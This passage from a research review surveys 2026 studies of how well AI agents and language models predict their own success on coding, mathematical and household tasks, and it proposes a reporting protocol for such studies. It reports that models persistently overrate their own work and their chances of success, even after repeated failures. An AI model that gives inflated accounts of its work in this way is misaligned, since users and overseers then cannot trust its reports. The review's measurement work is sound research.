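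The mean of calibrated estimates must match the success rate at every stage, so rises and falls should cancel out over many tasks. Claude's mean estimate fell by 41 points, so its estimates can't have been calibrated at every stage.

When Claude was 75% of the way through a task, its estimates of its chance of success were 10 points too low on average, the only case of underconfidence in the study. The gap is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. The underconfidence didn't last, since the estimates from reviews of Claude's finished work averaged 61%.

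To find out whether the growing doubt was informative, Kaddour and colleagues compared tasks that eventually passed with tasks that failed. Grouping by outcome is appropriate here because the question is whether the estimates discriminate between successes and failures. An agent that noticed real signs of trouble should have lowered its estimates more on the failures. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within about 5 points of each other, and Claude's fell slightly further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). A user who stopped tasks when Claude became doubtful would have been at least as likely to stop a task that was going to pass as one that was going to fail.

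Gemini may be an exception, since its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. With only 22 successes, though, the standard error is about 0.07.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on passed tasks and 12 on failed ones. This almost uniform shift improves calibration when estimates are too high but doesn't help to identify failures. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. An error that small on 100 tasks suggests that the scaling was fitted to the same tasks, but scaling fitted to other tasks might well also give an error below 0.30.

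With the prompt, the other two models' estimates seemed to separate failures from successes better. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on passed tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the apparent improvement needs a larger test.

The overconfidence doesn't come from models favouring their own work. In a trial with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's solutions 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's solutions higher, and GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks.

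### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments, mostly with older models. On the 1,140 Python problems described earlier, all the models were overconfident, but most ranked the problems better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, a model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, giving each contract a 50% chance of being solvable. Accepting every contract or declining at random would therefore earn nothing on average.

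By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen even though its AUC hadn't improved. It could already rank problems to some extent, but this ability only became profitable once it stopped accepting most contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made roughly no profit. All the models made approximately rational decisions given their stated estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

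Choosing problems by outcome makes this experiment weaker evidence of bias than the one that used all 1,140 problems. A model that was calibrated on the full set could be too optimistic on a set rebalanced to a 50% success rate, at least until it had enough results to adjust. But all the models still gave mean estimates above 50% on the ninth contract, after repeated failures.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because the models here judged their own work, whereas in the other study a separate agent judged the unfinished work. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve,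 which at first improved their AUC. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they failed too, and their AUC fell below its starting value.

### Results on newer models

Overconfidence persists in several models from 2026. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before acting. On the easier of two benchmarks, the overall bias was +13 points for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, +22 for Tmax-9B and +38 for Qwen3.5-9B, the latter two both small models. Each model's bias was 2 or 3 points higher on the harder benchmark.

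The weaker models were more overconfident, as in the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but mainly because they succeeded less often. On the easier benchmark, GLM had a success rate of 73% and a mean estimate of about 86%, compared with 55% and 77% for another model and 42% and 80% for Qwen. Qwen's success rate was 31 points lower than GLM's, but its mean estimate was only about 6 points lower.

Suvarna and colleagues also had each model attempt every task 32 times, which shows whether a failure was just bad luck. On one task, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did. Qwen's 32 failures are strong evidence that its estimate was wrong, whereas a single failure would have been weak evidence.

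On open mathematical problems, the gap was even larger. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with an estimate for each. They later removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the estimates averaged 62%, but the model settled only nine (10%). The 50% cutoff doesn't bias this comparison, because it selects problems by forecast rather than by outcome. A calibrated model would have settled about 54 of the 87.

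Some agents predict a score instead of the chance of passing. In the engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench* (2026), each model read the record of its finished work and predicted its score on hidden tests. Every model's predictions were too high on average, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The agents could measure their work on development tests, where they often scored higher than on the hidden tests. When the hidden cases were designed to differ from the development cases, the agents predicted only 27% of the drop in score.

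In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then rated their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. But its actual scores averaged 96.8%, which left it almost no room to guess too high. A model that rated all its work at about 85 would look overconfident if its scores averaged 65%, as Opus 4.8's did, and underconfident if they averaged 96.8%. Opus 5's underestimates therefore don't show that it judges its work more carefully than Opus 4.8 does.

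### Knowing which tasks will fail

A model can estimate its average success rate correctly and still choose the wrong tasks. Psychologists distinguish calibration from "metacognitive sensitivity", which is discrimination between one's own right and wrong answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies disagree about how well language models can tell the two kinds of answer apart.

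Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to decide whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger model. After learning from a stronger model's written explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths problems. It could solve 81.8% of the full set, where solving a problem means getting it right in at least one of five attempts. Although these rates almost match, only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting every problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, was right 87.8% of the time.

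Training a model to judge its own abilities can also change those abilities. When Yang and colleagues trained models only to output the correct decision, the models kept on average about a third of their original performance in maths. The researchers therefore retested every model after training, because comparing its decisions with its old results would have measured its knowledge of abilities it no longer had.

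Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate its chance of eventual success at every step of a simulated household task. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Repeated attempts at the same tasks showed that, from the first step, the model's estimates could identify tasks it would probably fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. An ordinary AUC combines these two abilities. It can also be raised by estimates that fall as an attempt gets longer, because length alone was a good predictor of failure in the recorded data.

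One training reward, the "balanced Brier" reward, gives successes and failures equal total weight within each task. If some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, the best single estimate under this reward is 50%, whether one in six attempts succeeded or five in six. The reward may help a model compare attempts at the same task, but it is not a proper score for the probability of success.

Other self-ratings may distinguish a model's successes from its failures better than confidence does. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The best rating had an AUC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, depending on the difficulty and the type of model. Effort was often the best predictor, with high effort indicating likely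 failure, especially on tasks that required reasoning.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe effort as the least over-optimistic rating. This finding is weaker because effort ratings aren't probabilities. Measuring their bias required converting them into estimates of success, and a different conversion would give a different bias. The AUC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

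They then tested whether reflecting on effort helped models decide when not to answer. On hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score for declining rose from 0.32 to 0.59. This score combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its potential errors that it avoided by declining. The model got only 28% right when it had to answer, so declining every question would have scored 0.84, and the higher F1 may partly mean that it declined more often. But accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from 32% to 39%, which declining more questions at random wouldn't achieve.

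An agent may also give a low estimate because the request is unclear rather than because the task is hard. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report their confidence in an action separately from their uncertainty about the request, and made them ask for clarification when that uncertainty was high. Stated confidence exceeded the success rate in all five models, so it was more useful for ranking than as a probability.

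### A reporting protocol

A study of self-assessment could avoid most of these problems by reporting five things:

1. How the researchers chose the tasks, when the agent gave its estimates and what it could see at the time.
2. The number of tasks, the success rate, the mean estimate and the overall bias, with its sign and standard error.
3. The number of tasks and the success rate at each level of estimate.
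4. A proper score next to the score of a constant forecast, and a measure of discrimination such as the AUC.
5. If the study groups estimates by outcome, the values that a calibrated forecaster could have at the same success rate.

The table applies the second and fourth items to Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews of finished work and to the conjectures.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (conjectures) |
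|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 73% | 77% | 61% | 62% |
| Overall bias, in points | +38 | +55 | +34 | +51 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Brier score of always giving the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

A constant forecast equal to the exact success rate is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows that rate in advance. But a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, which also beats all four models. Sol Ultra had the highest AUC, although with nine successes the standard error of that AUC is about 0.10, and some of the nine had closely related proofs.

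For the third item, Khaitan and colleagues report the results at each level of estimate:

| Estimate | Problems | Mean estimate | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |

The estimates were too high in every row, but problems rated 0.7 or higher were still about five times as likely to be solved as lower-rated problems (6 of 26, compared with 3 of 61). For these five groups, the Murphy decomposition gives a miscalibration of 0.27, a resolution of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.09. Recalibration could therefore remove most of the error, but the model's forecasts would then be only slightly better than a constant forecast of 10%.

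The fifth item prevents a misreading of the same data. Based on the row means, the estimates averaged about 70% on the solved problems and 61% on the unsolved ones. Without the success rate, a reader might conclude that the model was 30 points too pessimistic about the problems it solved, even though its estimates were too high at every level. A calibrated forecaster with this success rate could average at most 10% on the unsolved problems, so the 61% average is evidence of overconfidence.
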